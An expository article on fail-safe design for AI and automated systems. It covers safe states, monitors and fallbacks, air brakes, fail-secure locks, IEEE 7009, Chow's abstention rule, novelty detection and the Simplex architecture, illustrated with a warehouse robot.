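# Fail-safe design in AI systems and how it differs from intervenability

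## Failure, harm and the safe state

Fail-safe design and intervenability are two ways of keeping an automated system from doing harm when something goes wrong. A fail-safe system enters a safe state by itself, while an intervenable system lets a person step in before the harm happens. Engineers used both long before artificial intelligence, and many machines that can hurt people combine them.

A robot carries pallets around a warehouse and steers by camera. If the camera fails and the designers planned for that, the control software detects the missing picture and applies the brakes, whether or not anyone is watching. If they didn't plan for it, a floor supervisor who sees the robot still moving can press the red button on its side. The robot stops in both cases, but the automatic stop depends on a designer having foreseen the failure, perhaps years earlier, while the manual stop depends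 on someone being close by and acting quickly.

Commercial robots have both a protective stop and an emergency stop. Egawa and Mariani (2022), in *Functional Safety and AI technologies*, slides for an international standards workshop, use these as their two examples of a safety function, which brings equipment into a safe state or keeps it there. In the manual for one of Omron's mobile robots, the chapter *Operational Safety* describes how each stop ends. When something enters the zone that the robot's laser covers, the robot stops completely and waits at least two seconds. It then checks that it has room to move and plans a path around the obstacle, without anyone having to touch the robot. After someone presses the emergency button, the robot stays where it is until a person has resolved the problem and restarted it by hand.

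Standards writers have disagreed about how far to trust automatic restart. *New U.S. Standard Sets the Bar for Industrial Mobile Robot Safety*, from the International Federation of Robotics, describes two older American standards with different rules for what may happen after a protective stop. The standard for industrial robots, written when such robots were bolted in place, generally requires a person to restart the machine from outside its enclosure, so that nobody is still inside when it moves.

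### Faults, failures and hazards

*Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, broadly defines an AI system as one that uses AI techniques to make automated predictions, recommendations or decisions. An operator is a person with the authority and the means to act on such a system while it runs, such as a supervisor at a robot's stop button. This excludes a visitor who sees the robot coming but doesn't know the button exists. ISO/IEC's broader term, "controller", also covers non-human external agents, such as other software.

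Engineers distinguish between faults, errors and failures. A fault, as Egawa and Mariani define it, is an abnormal condition that may reduce or remove a unit's ability to do its job, such as a cracked solder joint in the camera. An error is a discrepancy between a computed or measured value and the true one, as when the robot registers four metres of free floor but there are only two. A failure occurs when the unit stops doing what its users require or does something else. A fault can exist long before it causes a failure, so the solder joint may stay cracked for months before the camera stops producing an image.

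None of these is yet harm. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), which reproduces an international technical report unchanged, limits harm to injury or damage to people's health, and damage to property or the environment. It defines a hazard as a potential source of harm. The textbook chapter *Safety*, written for people who build software around machine learning, also counts stress, financial loss and political polarisation as harm. It defines a hazard more exactly, as a condition of the system in which an accident can happen but need not. Its example is a delivery robot going too fast on a pavement while failing to recognise pedestrians. If the pavement is empty, the hazard passes unnoticed.

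The narrower definition suits machinery, but it leaves out nearly everything people worry about with an AI system that ranks job applicants or approves loans. The wider definition therefore fits AI in general better, although it makes harm much harder to measure.

### Reliability and safety

In *Engineering a Safer World*, the engineer Nancy Leveson treats reliability and safety as separate properties. Reliability is the probability that something meets its specified requirements over a given time and under given conditions. Safety is the absence of accidents, where an accident is an unplanned and unacceptable loss. Leveson uses this distinction to argue against the common assumption that a system becomes safer as its parts fail less often.

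Her example is a pressure tank. Thicker walls make the tank more reliable because it bursts less often. But when a thick-walled tank does burst, it bursts at a higher pressure, so the explosion is worse. The chapter *Safety* adds a relief valve, which lets gas out when the pressure gets too high. The designer can then use thinner, less reliable walls and still have a safer tank.

A system can also be unsafe when its parts are reliable. NASA lost the Mars Polar Lander in 1999 even though, according to *Engineering a Safer World*, its parts worked as specified. As expected, the landing legs produced spurious signals when they unfolded during the descent. The software treated the signals as a touchdown, as its requirements specified, and shut off the engines, so the spacecraft fell the rest of the way. More reliable legs or software would not have prevented the loss.

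Leveson (2003), in *White Paper on Approaches to Safety Engineering*, describes a case at a chemical plant in England that is even more relevant to fail-safe design, because the computer's response to faults had been planned. The programmers had been told that if a fault occurred anywhere in the plant, the computer should leave all the controls as they were and sound an alarm. It did this when it received a signal that a gearbox was low on oil. Catalyst had just been added to the reactor, and the flow of cooling water had only begun to increase, so the flow stayed low. The reactor overheated, and the relief valve worked as intended, releasing the contents into the atmosphere.

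An author with a thesis picked these two accidents, so they can't show how common such cases are. They do show that a system can cause harm in ways that even a complete list of component failures would miss. An unreliable system can also be safe. A warehouse robot that brakes for shadows ten times a shift is very unreliable, but it is safe in most aisles.

### What counts as a safe state

If safety isn't the same as working properly, it needs its own definition. The ISO/IEC vocabulary defines a safe state as one that "does not have or lead to unwanted consequences or loss of control". The words "lead to" mean that a state can be unsafe before any harm occurs. A robot rolling blind down an empty aisle has hurt nobody, but it is in an unsafe state because it may hurt someone.

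ISO/IEC class a system that can't receive or carry out instructions as "out of control", and they count this loss of control as an unsafe state however little damage the system is doing. A robot parked harmlessly in a corner with a dead radio link would be in an unsafe state because no command can reach it. Their definition therefore already includes a measure of intervenability, which is reasonable for a document about controllability but makes it harder to compare fail-safe design with intervenability. For that comparison, it is better to define a safe state as a condition of the system that neither causes nor leads to unacceptable harm in the circumstances. The circumstances matter because, as Leveson points out, a nuclear plant can rely on shutting down, but an aircraft in flight often can't.

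The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report by a committee of American experts, calls it a misconception that a system is simply safe or unsafe. Risk combines how often harm occurs with how severe it is, and a system is safe when its risk is below what society will tolerate in that setting. A designer still has to classify each state as safe or unsafe, because the system must either apply the brakes or not. The tolerated level of risk determines where the designer draws that line.

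ISO/IEC define an unsafe state as any state that isn't safe, and a note adds that uncertain states count as unsafe. They give no reason, but one follows fairly directly from the definition. Calling a state safe is a claim about its consequences, and nobody can justify that claim without knowing what state the system is in. The robot with the dark camera may well have a clear aisle in front of it, but under this rule, whoever wants to keep it driving has to show that the aisle is clear.

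A second reason concerns control. ISO/IEC set two conditions for controlling an AI system: it must be able to present its state to the controller, and to accept and carry out instructions. An uncertain state undermines the first condition. A supervisor who can't tell whether the robot is about to brake or to turn doesn't know which command would help. The rule does cause some stops that turn out to have been unnecessary.

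A system can also fail and still be in a safe state. ISO/IEC give the example of an AI system that evaluates credit applications and blocks a loan because it wrongly predicts that the applicant won't repay. The system has failed to operate as specified, but on their reading this alone doesn't put it in an unsafe state. That seems right from the bank's perspective. The applicant, who has lost a loan for no good reason, might disagree, and the wider definition of harm in *Safety* would support that objection. Whether a refusal is safe depends on whose losses count, which can't be decided from a definition of the safe state alone.

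### Wrong answers from working parts

None of this is peculiar to AI. What learned models add is a way of being wrong that leaves no broken part behind.

In ordinary software, a programmer writes the rules, and a tester can compare what the program does with what the specification requires. A machine-learning model learns its behaviour from examples. Training adjusts millions or billions of numbers in the model to reduce a "loss function", which measures the model's mistakes on the example data. The National Academies explain that training rarely brings the loss to zero, and that even a model with zero loss on its training data can still make mistakes on new images.

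Suppose the warehouse robot has such a model, and the model misclassifies a sheet of clear plastic hanging off a pallet as open floor. The camera and processor are working properly, and the model's weights are unchanged since training. By Egawa and Mariani's definition there is no fault, because nothing is in an abnormal condition. There is still an error, and there is a failure if the robot drives into the pallet.

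The gap in the training data could itself be considered a fault, only an earlier one. It resembles what safety engineers call a systematic failure, which the Bureau of Indian Standards text defines as one tied in a deterministic way to a cause that only a change to the design, the procedures or the like can remove. The definition fits the case of the plastic sheet, which could well fool the same model again. But classifying the error this way does little to help the robot detect it, because a self-test looks for parts that have departed from their design, and here no part has.

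Failure is hard to define for learned models because it always refers to a requirement. *Engineering a Safer World* concludes that there can be no failure where nobody has stated or assumed a requirement. Learned models come close to that condition because, according to *Safety*, they have no meaningful functional specification, and for some tasks people can't even say what a correct answer would be. The chapter recommends treating every model as an unreliable component and building safety into the system around it.

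A National Academies committee compared the error rates of machine learning with those of safety-critical software. On ImageNet, a standard test in which a model names the object in a photograph, an error rate of 5 percent is considered excellent. Established methods for safety-critical software allow failure rates below one in a billion. The comparison is loose because it sets wrong labels on single photographs against failures of a whole subsystem, and a well-designed system won't turn every wrong label into a failure. But the gap is more than seven orders of magnitude, which is large enough to matter even in a loose comparison, and the committee considers it essentially impossible to close through statistical learning alone.

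Errors matter less when they are easy to detect. Simple software can detect a dead camera because the picture is missing, but a model that has misread a picture returns an answer of the same form as a correct one. Existing methods also have difficulty deciding whether a new input resembles anything in the training data, which the National Academies list as an open problem. In an experiment that *Safety* recounts, a few small stickers on a stop sign were enough to make a model classify it as a speed limit sign. The Bureau of Indian Standards text separates attacks of this sort from those that corrupt the software. In the sticker attack, the program runs correctly but computes the wrong output. Fog, a tilted sign or an ageing sensor can have a similar effect without an attacker.

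A model that did well in testing can get worse over time, even if no one changes it, because its inputs become less like the training data. The Bureau of Indian Standards text calls this data drift and gives everyday examples, such as a change of season, different lighting or a replacement sensor with a slightly different voltage. In concept drift, the right answer changes while the inputs look the same. For example, a model might use a distance sensor to judge whether a worker is standing far enough from a machine. If the factory later runs the machine faster, the old distance is no longer enough, but the sensor data doesn't show this.

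This makes the rule about uncertain states more demanding than it first appears. ISO/IEC acknowledge that nobody can determine all the possible outputs of a deep-learning model in advance, so a system built on one can always have states that its designers never identified. Since designers can't mark every safe state, they can instead pick one condition they understand well, such as standing still with the brakes on, and arrange for the system to reach it by itself or for an operator to put it there.

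If a robot's camera goes dark, either an automatic stop or a human supervisor may be enough. If the camera works but the system gets a wrong answer, nothing may trigger the automatic stop, and the supervisor may be the only one in the building who can see the problem. The robot can also stop exactly as intended and block a fire exit. These cases raise two questions. The first is how a safeguard that acts by itself differs from one that needs a person, and how far each depends on the other. The second is when a fail-safe default, meaning what the system does when it has no valid instruction, signal or confident result, fails to prevent harm.

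## What makes a design fail-safe

The international standard ISO/IEC 25010 formally defines "fail safe". It divides the quality of software and other computing products into nine characteristics. The second edition (ISO/IEC, 2023) added safety as a characteristic and made "fail safe" one of its five parts. A fail-safe product can "automatically place itself in a safe operating mode" when it fails, or can "revert to a safe condition", according to the wording reproduced in arc42's *fail safe*, an online reference on software quality.

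The word "automatically" excludes a robot that stops only because a supervisor pressed its button. The definition also covers only failures of the product itself. ISO/IEC treat the response to other dangers as a separate quality, "operational constraint", and arc42's *operational constraint* lists their two examples: a control that keeps an aircraft from stalling because of weather or pilot error, and a cap on the radiation that a medical device releases, whatever the operator enters. These limits can act even when nothing in the aircraft or the device has failed. By the same reasoning, a warehouse robot that stops for a person in its path is constraining its operation, while a robot that brakes because its camera has failed is failing safe. Both stops may use the same brakes, but testing the robot with people in its path doesn't show whether it will stop when its camera fails.

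Definitions differ on how safe the "safe condition" has to be. According to arc42, a fail-safe system that fails remains at least as safe as it was before. Few moving machines could meet that standard. A lorry that stops in a motorway lane after a steering fault is in more danger than it was while driving normally, though in far less than if it had kept going. *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* (Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues, 2021) sets a more practical standard, requiring only that the system pose no unreasonable risk.

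A January draft of a companion standard (ISO/IEC, 2026) proposes a measure of how fail-safe a product is. The tester counts the specified risk scenarios in which the product malfunctions and switches itself to a safe mode, then divides by the total number of specified scenarios. Read literally, this formula can give a more reliable product a lower score. A robot that gets through 5 of 20 scenarios without malfunctioning, and malfunctions but stops safely in the other 15, scores 75 percent, while a robot that malfunctions and stops safely in all 20 scores 100 percent. The measure also has no time limit, although the draft's measure for hazard warnings does, and it doesn't count failures in scenarios that nobody thought to specify.

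### Brakes that need pressure to stay off

On the first trains with air brakes, the driver stopped the train by sending compressed air down a pipe to the brakes on each carriage. If a hose between two carriages burst, the air escaped and the brakes didn't work. The automatic air brake, which George Westinghouse introduced in the 1870s, instead applies the brakes when the pressure in the pipe drops.

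A compressor on the locomotive keeps a pipe along the whole train under pressure. Each carriage has its own small tank of air, a brake cylinder and a valve connected to the pipe. While the pipe is at full pressure, the valve lets air from the pipe fill the tank and vents the cylinder, so the brakes stay off. To slow down, the driver lets some air out of the pipe. The drop in pressure moves the valve on each carriage, and air flows from the tank into the cylinder and presses the brake shoes against the wheels. A burst hose also empties the pipe, so the train brakes hard. If a coupling breaks, the hoses separate and both parts of the train stop.

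This is a passive fail-safe because the failure itself removes what was holding the brakes off, so no component has to detect that the hose has burst or send a command. Engineers call this principle "de-energise to safe". In arc42's description, a valve closes or a brake engages because a valid signal is absent. A dead man's switch works the same way, triggering when a person's hand stops pressing it.

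The air brake is fail-safe against a loss of pressure, but not against every brake pipe fault. If someone closes a tap in the pipe between two carriages, the air behind the tap stays at full pressure, so the driver can no longer apply the rear brakes. The braking force comes from stored air, which slowly leaks away, so a crew parking a train also has to put on the handbrakes.

Passive protection is especially valuable when a system has very little time to react. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026) describes how this works at the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva. When equipment starts to fail slowly, the protection system can detect the problem and extract the beam before it damages anything. When a failure develops too fast for that, the accelerator depends on collimators and absorbers, which are already in place and take up the stray energy.

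A passive design works only if the failure removes something physical, such as pressure, current or a spring's tension. For instance, if a robot's brakes are held off by a signal from its camera, they engage when the camera dies. But they stay off if the camera works and the model misclassifies a plastic sheet as open floor, because no signal has been lost. Most fail-safes for AI systems therefore have to be active, with a monitor that detects the failure and triggers the fallback.

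### The parts of an active fail-safe

Designing an active fail-safe begins with a list of the failures it should handle. Stolte and colleagues argue that "fail-safe" describes how a system behaves under a particular combination of faults, and that a system with even one uncovered combination can't be called fail-safe as a whole. Twenty possible faults, each present or absent, give more than a million combinations. Car makers often limit the problem by assuming that only one fault occurs at a time, so their claims don't cover two simultaneous faults.

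The standards body ASTM defines fail-safe to cover only normal and expected failures. In December 2024, ASTM (2024) registered a proposal to make the definition apply all the time, partly because the current definition differs from the one in EN 13814, the European standard for amusement rides. An engineer can't demonstrate that a ride is safe after every possible failure, so the unrestricted definition may produce claims that nobody can check, even though passengers would presumably prefer it. A claim limited to specified failures is weaker but easier to test.

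The monitor watches for signs of these failures. In the warehouse robot, it might check that a new picture arrives every tenth of a second, that each distance reading is physically possible, and that the control program keeps sending a regular "heartbeat" signal. The trigger is the condition under which the monitor starts the fallback, such as three missing pictures in a row. It has to be sensitive enough that the robot doesn't keep running in a dangerous condition, but not so sensitive that it reacts to harmless glitches. If such glitches keep stopping the robot, arc42 warns, operators may eventually disable the safeguard.

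A monitor is of little use if it fails along with the part it is watching. Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, a report from a workshop of researchers, describe a robot for inspecting nuclear plants whose safety system runs in parallel with its control system. The two have to be physically separate and independent. The formula that *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* gives for two safeguards helps to explain why. The probability that both fail when needed is roughly

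q_cc + (1 − q_cc) × q₁ × q₂

where q₁ and q₂ are the probabilities that each fails on its own, and q_cc is the probability of a common-cause failure, one event that disables both. If each safeguard fails once in 100 times and they share nothing, both fail once in 10,000 times. If they share a power supply that fails once in 1,000 times, the combined figure rises to about 11 in 10,000. Nearly all of the remaining risk then comes from the power supply, and improving either safeguard would make almost no difference.

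The monitor can also be much simpler than the part it watches. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) proposes pairing a complex AI component in a car, such as the one that recognises obstacles, with a simple monitor that engineers can verify formally. The monitor checks whether the AI's output stays within a preset safe range and starts the move to a safe state if it doesn't. The approach is feasible because checking a range is easier than recognising obstacles, but the monitor will miss a wrong output that falls within the range.

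The fallback is the simpler behaviour that takes over after a failure. A warehouse robot can brake, but a drone that cuts its motors will fall. Farrell and colleagues describe a project on drones for inspecting underground mines, where satellite navigation doesn't work and a drone may lose its signal. The drone's fallback is to retrace its path and land. This requires it to keep flying and avoiding walls after the failure, so the parts it needs to do that must still be working.

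A fallback can also stop halfway. In arc42's example, one actuator halts while another continues, as when a robot's wheels lock while its lift keeps raising a pallet. To find such problems, arc42 recommends deliberately causing each listed failure and checking that the system reaches its safe state in time. Its example limit is 500 milliseconds, during which a robot moving at 1.5 metres per second could travel 75 centimetres. The tester should also interrupt the transition, for example by cutting the power partway through, to see what state the system ends up in.

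Once the system has reached the safe state, it has to stay there. Stolte and colleagues cite two automotive electronics textbooks, according to which a system may leave the safe state only after a further measure, such as an external reset. Without this requirement, a robot with a loose camera cable might stop, drive off when the picture returns and lose it again at the next bump, because its monitor can detect the picture but not whether anyone has fixed the cable.

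Designers can combine the active and passive approaches by having the monitor send a continuous signal that keeps the brakes released. If the monitor crashes or loses power, the signal ends and the robot stops. This does not protect against a monitor that is still running but has failed to detect a problem.

### Denying access by default

In computer security, "fail-safe defaults" is one of eight design principles that Saltzer and Schroeder set out in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). Under this principle, a system should base access on permission rather than exclusion, refusing it by default.

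A company can restrict access to a payroll file by listing either the people who may open it or the people who may not. Both methods work while the lists are correct. If a clerk leaves a name off the list of permitted people, the system refuses someone who should have access, and that person complains. Leaving a name off the list of excluded people admits someone who shouldn't see the file and has little reason to report the mistake. Saltzer and Schroeder favoured listing the permitted people because mistakes then tend to result in a refusal, which people notice quickly. Arc42 extends the principle to breakdowns, so that the system also refuses access when it can't complete its check.

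Denying access by default protects information from people who shouldn't see or change it, but it doesn't necessarily protect anyone's health. If a hospital's login server fails, a system with this default will keep every patient's records confidential, but it will also prevent a doctor from finding out that an unconscious patient is allergic to penicillin. The hospital can provide an emergency override that lets the doctor in and logs who used it, but someone has to foresee the need for it and build it.

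Cryptosmith's *Security Design Principles* illustrates the principle with a shop's emergency exit, which people can open from the inside but not from the outside. This protects both the stock and the customers, but the principle is usually harder on legitimate users than the example suggests. The hospital's system can't tell the doctor from an intruder until the login server is working again, so it keeps both out.

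### A door in a fire and an aircraft in flight

Electric locks illustrate the conflict between security and safety. A fail-safe lock needs current to stay locked, so if a fire cuts the power, the door unlocks and people can leave. A fail-secure lock needs current to unlock, so the door stays locked. That protects whatever is behind it but may trap anyone inside unless the door also has a mechanical handle. Both locks respond automatically to the same failure, and the choice between them depends on whether the designer is more worried about burglary or fire. A locksmith would call Saltzer and Schroeder's "fail-safe" default fail-secure.

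A fault-tolerant lock has a backup battery, so it keeps working when the mains power fails. In a fire this may be the worst of the three designs, because the lock keeps the door shut unless a separate signal from the fire alarm releases it. ISO/IEC list fault tolerance under reliability and fail safe under safety, and the distinction matters here because a reliable lock can still be unsafe.

The simplest solution is a doorway with no lock, which is inherently safe against the hazard of a failed lock trapping someone. A fail-safe lock can still fail, as arc42 points out about fail-safe systems generally, but its design limits the consequences.

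An aircraft can't stop in the air, so switching off a faulty flight computer is safe only if something else can fly the plane. Airliners with electronic flight controls therefore carry several computers, and the others take over when one fails. Such a system is called fail-operational because it keeps performing its essential function after a failure.

Stolte and colleagues distinguish systems that keep their full performance from those that lose some of it. They classify a system's behaviour after a given combination of faults as follows.

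| Behaviour | Safe state? | Still performs its function? | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fail-operational | Yes | Yes | At least the normal level |
| Fail-degraded | Yes | Yes | Below the normal level |
| Fail-safe | Yes | No | None |
| Fail-unsafe | No | Possibly | Any |

Under this scheme, a twin-engined airliner that loses one engine and flies on to the nearest airport is fail-degraded. Many engineers would call it fail-operational, because it still performs its most important function. Usage varies even more for "fail-safe". Stolte and colleagues found that Möller and Hansson, writing about nuclear safety, use the term for a system designed not to fail at all. They use "safe fail" for what most engineers call fail-safe. A buyer who sees either term in a specification would do well to ask for the definition.

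The right label also depends on which part of the machine is being described. Stolte and colleagues give the example of a car in which two electric motors steer the wheels, with no mechanical link to the steering wheel. When one motor develops a fault, it stops applying force and so fails safe. If the other motor is strong enough to do all the steering, the whole steering system is fail-operational. If it is weaker but can still steer the car safely, the system is fail-degraded. If it can't, the first motor's safe state has left the car without adequate steering. Engineers can build a fail-operational system out of fail-safe parts if there are enough of them and a failed part doesn't obstruct the rest.

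*Key Safety Design Overview in AI-driven Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) argues that cars which do most of the driving themselves need to be fail-operational, because a person who relies on the car to drive may not be ready to take over, and because a car that stops after every major failure holds up traffic. The argument is persuasive for a car in a fast lane, which has to keep steering for at least as long as it takes to pull over. But in most cases a fail-operational system only needs to work until the car reaches somewhere it can safely stop, rather than for the rest of the journey.

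### IEEE 7009-2024

The engineering association IEEE has published a standard, IEEE 7009-2024, on fail-safe design for autonomous and semi-autonomous systems. IEEE (2024) describes it as a technical baseline of methods and tools for developing, implementing and using effective fail-safe mechanisms. It is meant to help developers, users and regulators design these mechanisms in a "robust, transparent, and accountable manner". In *A Brief Introduction To The Evidence Base*, Wallace, chair of the group that wrote the standard, calls it a framework based on requirements.

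In *Evolution of the IEEE P7009 Standard*, written while the standard was still a draft, Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2022) list worn components, stresses from the operating environment and the system's inadequate model of that environment as causes of failure. A robot that mistakes plastic for open floor would fall under the last of these. They also work through two use cases, one from a heavily regulated sector and one from a lightly regulated sector.

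In its 2017 request to start the project, IEEE also planned procedures for measuring, testing and certifying how well a system fails safely "on a scale from weak to strong", along with instructions for improving a poor result. The scope of the published standard, IEEE 7009, no longer mentions a scale or certification. A single scale would have been hard to defend anyway. If fail-safety is relative to a list of failures, as Stolte and colleagues argue, there is no obvious way to rank a robot that handles three failures perfectly against one that handles thirty fairly well.

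The request set October 2019 as the target for completing the draft, but IEEE only approved the standard in May 2024 and published it that July. A month later, the group released the *7009X Evidence Base* (2024), a list of the literature it had used. According to Wallace, the group searched a larger collection, originally assembled to inform decisions in industry, for sources that matched at least one of 40 terms, including "fail-safe", "monitor" and "harm". Since the terms also included "error", "event" and "risk", the search can't have excluded much writing on safety. The main selection came afterwards, when reviewers decided which of the matching sources to include.

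The released version has 505 sources, about a fifth of the larger collection. Wallace classifies 365 of them as syntheses of earlier research, only 70 as empirical studies, and 44 as standards. The list was shorter while the group was writing the standard. The June 2023 version, the last before members began voting, had 322 sources, and some later additions belong to a planned extension. Wallace warns that a source's inclusion doesn't mean it influenced the standard. The list is good evidence that the group read widely, but not that any requirement in the standard prevents accidents.

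IEEE approved the extension project, under the working number P7009.1, in November 2024. The planned *Standard for Safety Management of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Systems* is to cover interventions when a system behaves anomalously. The 2026 workshop report by Farrell and colleagues lists IEEE 7009 among the standards that offer initial guidance, but concludes that existing standards poorly suit systems that learn, adapt and operate in open environments.

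## How AI systems detect trouble and fall back

A learned model can be wrong even when every part of the system works, so a monitor that checks only for broken parts will miss the error. Designers have monitors check other things, such as how confident the model is, how close a machine is to a collision, whether a car is still on the kind of road it was designed for, or what a user has asked for. Fallbacks range from leaving a question unanswered to parking on the hard shoulder.

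### Declining to answer

The simplest fallback is abstention, in which a model declines to answer or decide because it is too uncertain. For instance, a model that reads handwritten postcodes can pass the doubtful ones to a clerk. In two papers from 1957 and 1970, C. K. Chow worked out when a machine should abstain. *Robust Hypothesis Testing with Abstention* (2025) still cites both.

Suppose a wrong answer costs 1, abstaining costs d and a right answer costs nothing. The model assigns a probability to each possible answer, and p is the highest of them. If the model gives its top answer, it will be wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost of answering is

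(1 − p) × 1 = 1 − p

Abstaining incurs a loss of d whatever the right answer is, while giving the top answer, which has probability p, incurs an expected loss of 1 − p. Chow's rule is therefore to abstain if p is below 1 − d and otherwise give the top answer. When p is exactly 1 − d, the two options have the same expected loss, and *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) breaks the tie by abstaining.

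The threshold depends only on d, the ratio of the abstention penalty to the error penalty. If the penalty is 10 for an error and 1 for an abstention, d is 0.1 and the threshold is 0.9. At a top probability of 0.85, answering has an expected penalty of 0.15 × 10 = 1.5, so the model should abstain. At 0.95 the expected penalty is 0.5, so it should answer. If the clerk has a backlog and the penalty for each abstention rises to 3, the threshold falls to 0.7. With only two possible answers, the top probability is never below 0.5, so the model should never abstain if the abstention penalty is more than half the error penalty.

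The rule works only if the probabilities are calibrated, which means that answers with a probability of 0.9 are right 90 percent of the time. The National Academies give the example of a component that predicts where a pedestrian is heading. If it gives a set of destinations a probability of 0.99, the true destination must be in that set 99 percent of the time. Suppose the postcode model reports 0.95 but is right only 80 percent of the time. If the penalty is 10 for an error and 1 for abstaining, the rule makes the model answer even though the true expected penalty is 2, twice that of abstaining. An underconfident model sends the clerk postcodes that it could have read.

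Many classifiers calculate their probabilities with a "softmax" function, which turns the model's raw scores into positive numbers that add up to 1 but are not necessarily calibrated. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) shows that the best decision about when such a model should abstain depends on how far its probabilities are from the true ones, which the model can't compute directly. According to *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018), Chow's rule is optimal only with exact probabilities, which nobody has in practice, and known error costs, which are usually unavailable.

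This is less damaging than it sounds, because the model only has to get the probability on the right side of the threshold. In an example from *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020), the penalty for abstaining is 0.2, so the threshold is 0.8 and the decision is the same whether the true probability is 0.88 or 0.96.

Engineers calibrate a model by comparing its stated probabilities with its actual results on separate data and correcting for the difference. The National Academies report that this takes comparatively little data, but that the data must closely resemble what the model will encounter in use. For example, a model calibrated on data from clear weather may be badly overconfident in fog.

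Abstention covers failures that the model can detect as uncertainty. Its safe state is to leave the question unanswered, which is safe only if someone else deals with the question and the delay does no harm. An hour's delay is acceptable when a clerk has to read a postcode, but not when a car has to detect a pedestrian in front of it.

### Unfamiliar inputs

Chow's rule also depends on the right answer being one of the model's options. If a model has learned to recognise ten kinds of parcel and a dog walks past the camera, it must still divide its probability among those ten kinds, and it may give one of them a probability of 0.97. The National Academies therefore recommend that every learned component have its own novelty detector, which raises an alarm when an input is too unfamiliar to process reliably.

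A neural network converts each image into a representation, a list of numbers that describes the features it has learned to use. A novelty detector compares the representation of a new object with those of familiar ones and raises an alarm if they differ too much. But a network learns only the features that help with its training task. If the warehouse robot's model learned to tell pallets from people by their height and outline, it may have no feature that represents transparency. A sheet of clear plastic could have nearly the same representation as open floor, and the detector would not raise an alarm.

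Training on more varied data reduces this problem but can't eliminate it. In *Integrating machine learning into safety-critical systems*, Dietterich (2025) describes AI methods for detecting anomalies as mature and credits deep learning and large vision models with major improvements, but he concludes that no method can be guaranteed to detect every novelty.

Testing a novelty detector is also difficult. Once engineers have collected pictures of an unfamiliar object, they will usually want to train the model on them, and then the object is no longer unfamiliar. They can hold some pictures back for testing, but the result is informative only if the unfamiliar objects the system meets later resemble the ones in the test. The National Academies point out that nobody can check whether they do before the system is in use.

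Another detector checks whether the whole system is within its operational design domain, the set of conditions for which its designers built it. In the National Academies' example, a car should drive itself only on motorways, by day and in good weather. It uses satellite positioning to locate itself and a camera to measure the light and look for fog, and it operates only if every condition is met, though it will keep driving if the camera misses the fog. To train such a detector, engineers collect examples of all the ways the car could leave its domain, then set the threshold so that the detector catches nearly every departure without too many false alarms.

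An AI system can respond to an alarm by gathering more information instead of stopping completely. If a car's vision system can't identify an object 100 metres ahead, the National Academies suggest that the car slow down and move closer, which may be enough to identify it. At night the car could also turn up its headlights. This works when the system detects its own uncertainty and has time to gather more data.

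### Handing control to a simpler controller

The Simplex architecture has an advanced controller (here, the AI model) that performs well but that nobody can fully verify, a trusted controller simple enough to verify, and a decision module that switches between them. The module checks whether the trusted controller could still keep the machine safe if the model turned out to be wrong, so it doesn't have to determine whether the model is right.

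In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha (2008) explains the idea with a program that sorts a list. Engineers have verified a slow sorting program but can't verify a faster one. The fast program rearranges the items, while a small verified program stops it from changing, adding or deleting any. The small program then checks that the result is in order. If the fast program gives a wrong result or takes too long, the slow one sorts the list, so the final output is correct even when the fast program fails.

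A command to a robot is harder to check than a sorted list, because there may be no way to tell whether it is correct. Sha's decision module instead checks where the command would lead. It rejects any command that might take the robot into a state from which the trusted controller can't recover it, and allows the rest.

Suppose the warehouse robot is moving towards a wall at 2 metres per second, and its trusted controller can only brake, at 1 metre per second squared. The braking distance is the speed squared divided by twice the deceleration, or 2 metres. The decision module checks the distance every 0.1 seconds, and the robot travels another 0.2 metres between checks. The module must therefore switch at a distance of at least

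v² / (2a) + v × T = 2 + 0.2 = 2.2 metres

where v is the speed, a is the deceleration and T is the time between checks. If the module left the advanced controller in charge at 2.15 metres, the next check would come at 1.95 metres, which is too late to stop.

This calculation assumes that the robot doesn't speed up between checks, that the brakes act at once and that the distance reading is exact. The deceleration matters most. If a wet floor halves the deceleration, the robot needs 4.2 metres, and if it still switches at 2.2 metres it will hit the wall at about 1.3 metres per second. Checking ten times as often would reduce the switching distance by only 18 centimetres.

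The trusted controller can do less than the advanced one. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) requires only that it be simple, verified and able to maintain or restore safety. It can also keep the machine running instead of stopping it. In Sha's example, the Boeing 777 has a sophisticated normal controller and a secondary one based on the control laws of the 747, which had been in use for over 25 years. The aircraft should stay within the range of conditions that the secondary controller can handle while the normal one is in use.

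A second copy of the advanced controller would be a poor substitute because, as *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) explains, copies are vulnerable to the same design faults, which are common in learned components. If one copy mistakes plastic for open floor, the other will too. *GURU* (2026) notes a similar concern in nuclear plants, where experience with digital controls suggests that software faults shared by identical copies are the main common-cause problem.

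The decision module also needs a rule for switching back. If it returned control as soon as the robot was barely safe, the advanced controller might immediately cause trouble again, and rapid switching can make a machine unstable even when each controller is stable by itself. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) presents a decision module for a parcel delivery robot that predicts the robot's state one control period ahead and switches away from the advanced controller if that state is outside the safe region. It then waits for a minimum "dwell time" before giving control back.

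Jäger and colleagues define the safe region as every state from which the trusted controller can stabilise the robot, except those that break a safety rule. Their rule requires the robot to stay within 1 metre of its planned path, because the pavement is about 2 metres wide. This limit seems generous, since a robot whose path runs down the middle could reach the kerb without exceeding it. In simulations, supported by preliminary field tests, their controller stayed within its safety limits and performed about as well as established methods.

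For a robot approaching a wall, a single formula gives the boundary of the safe region. For more complex machines, the switching rule is limited mainly by how hard this region is to describe, according to *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026). The trusted controller takes over unnecessarily if engineers draw the region too small, and may take over too late if they draw it too large.

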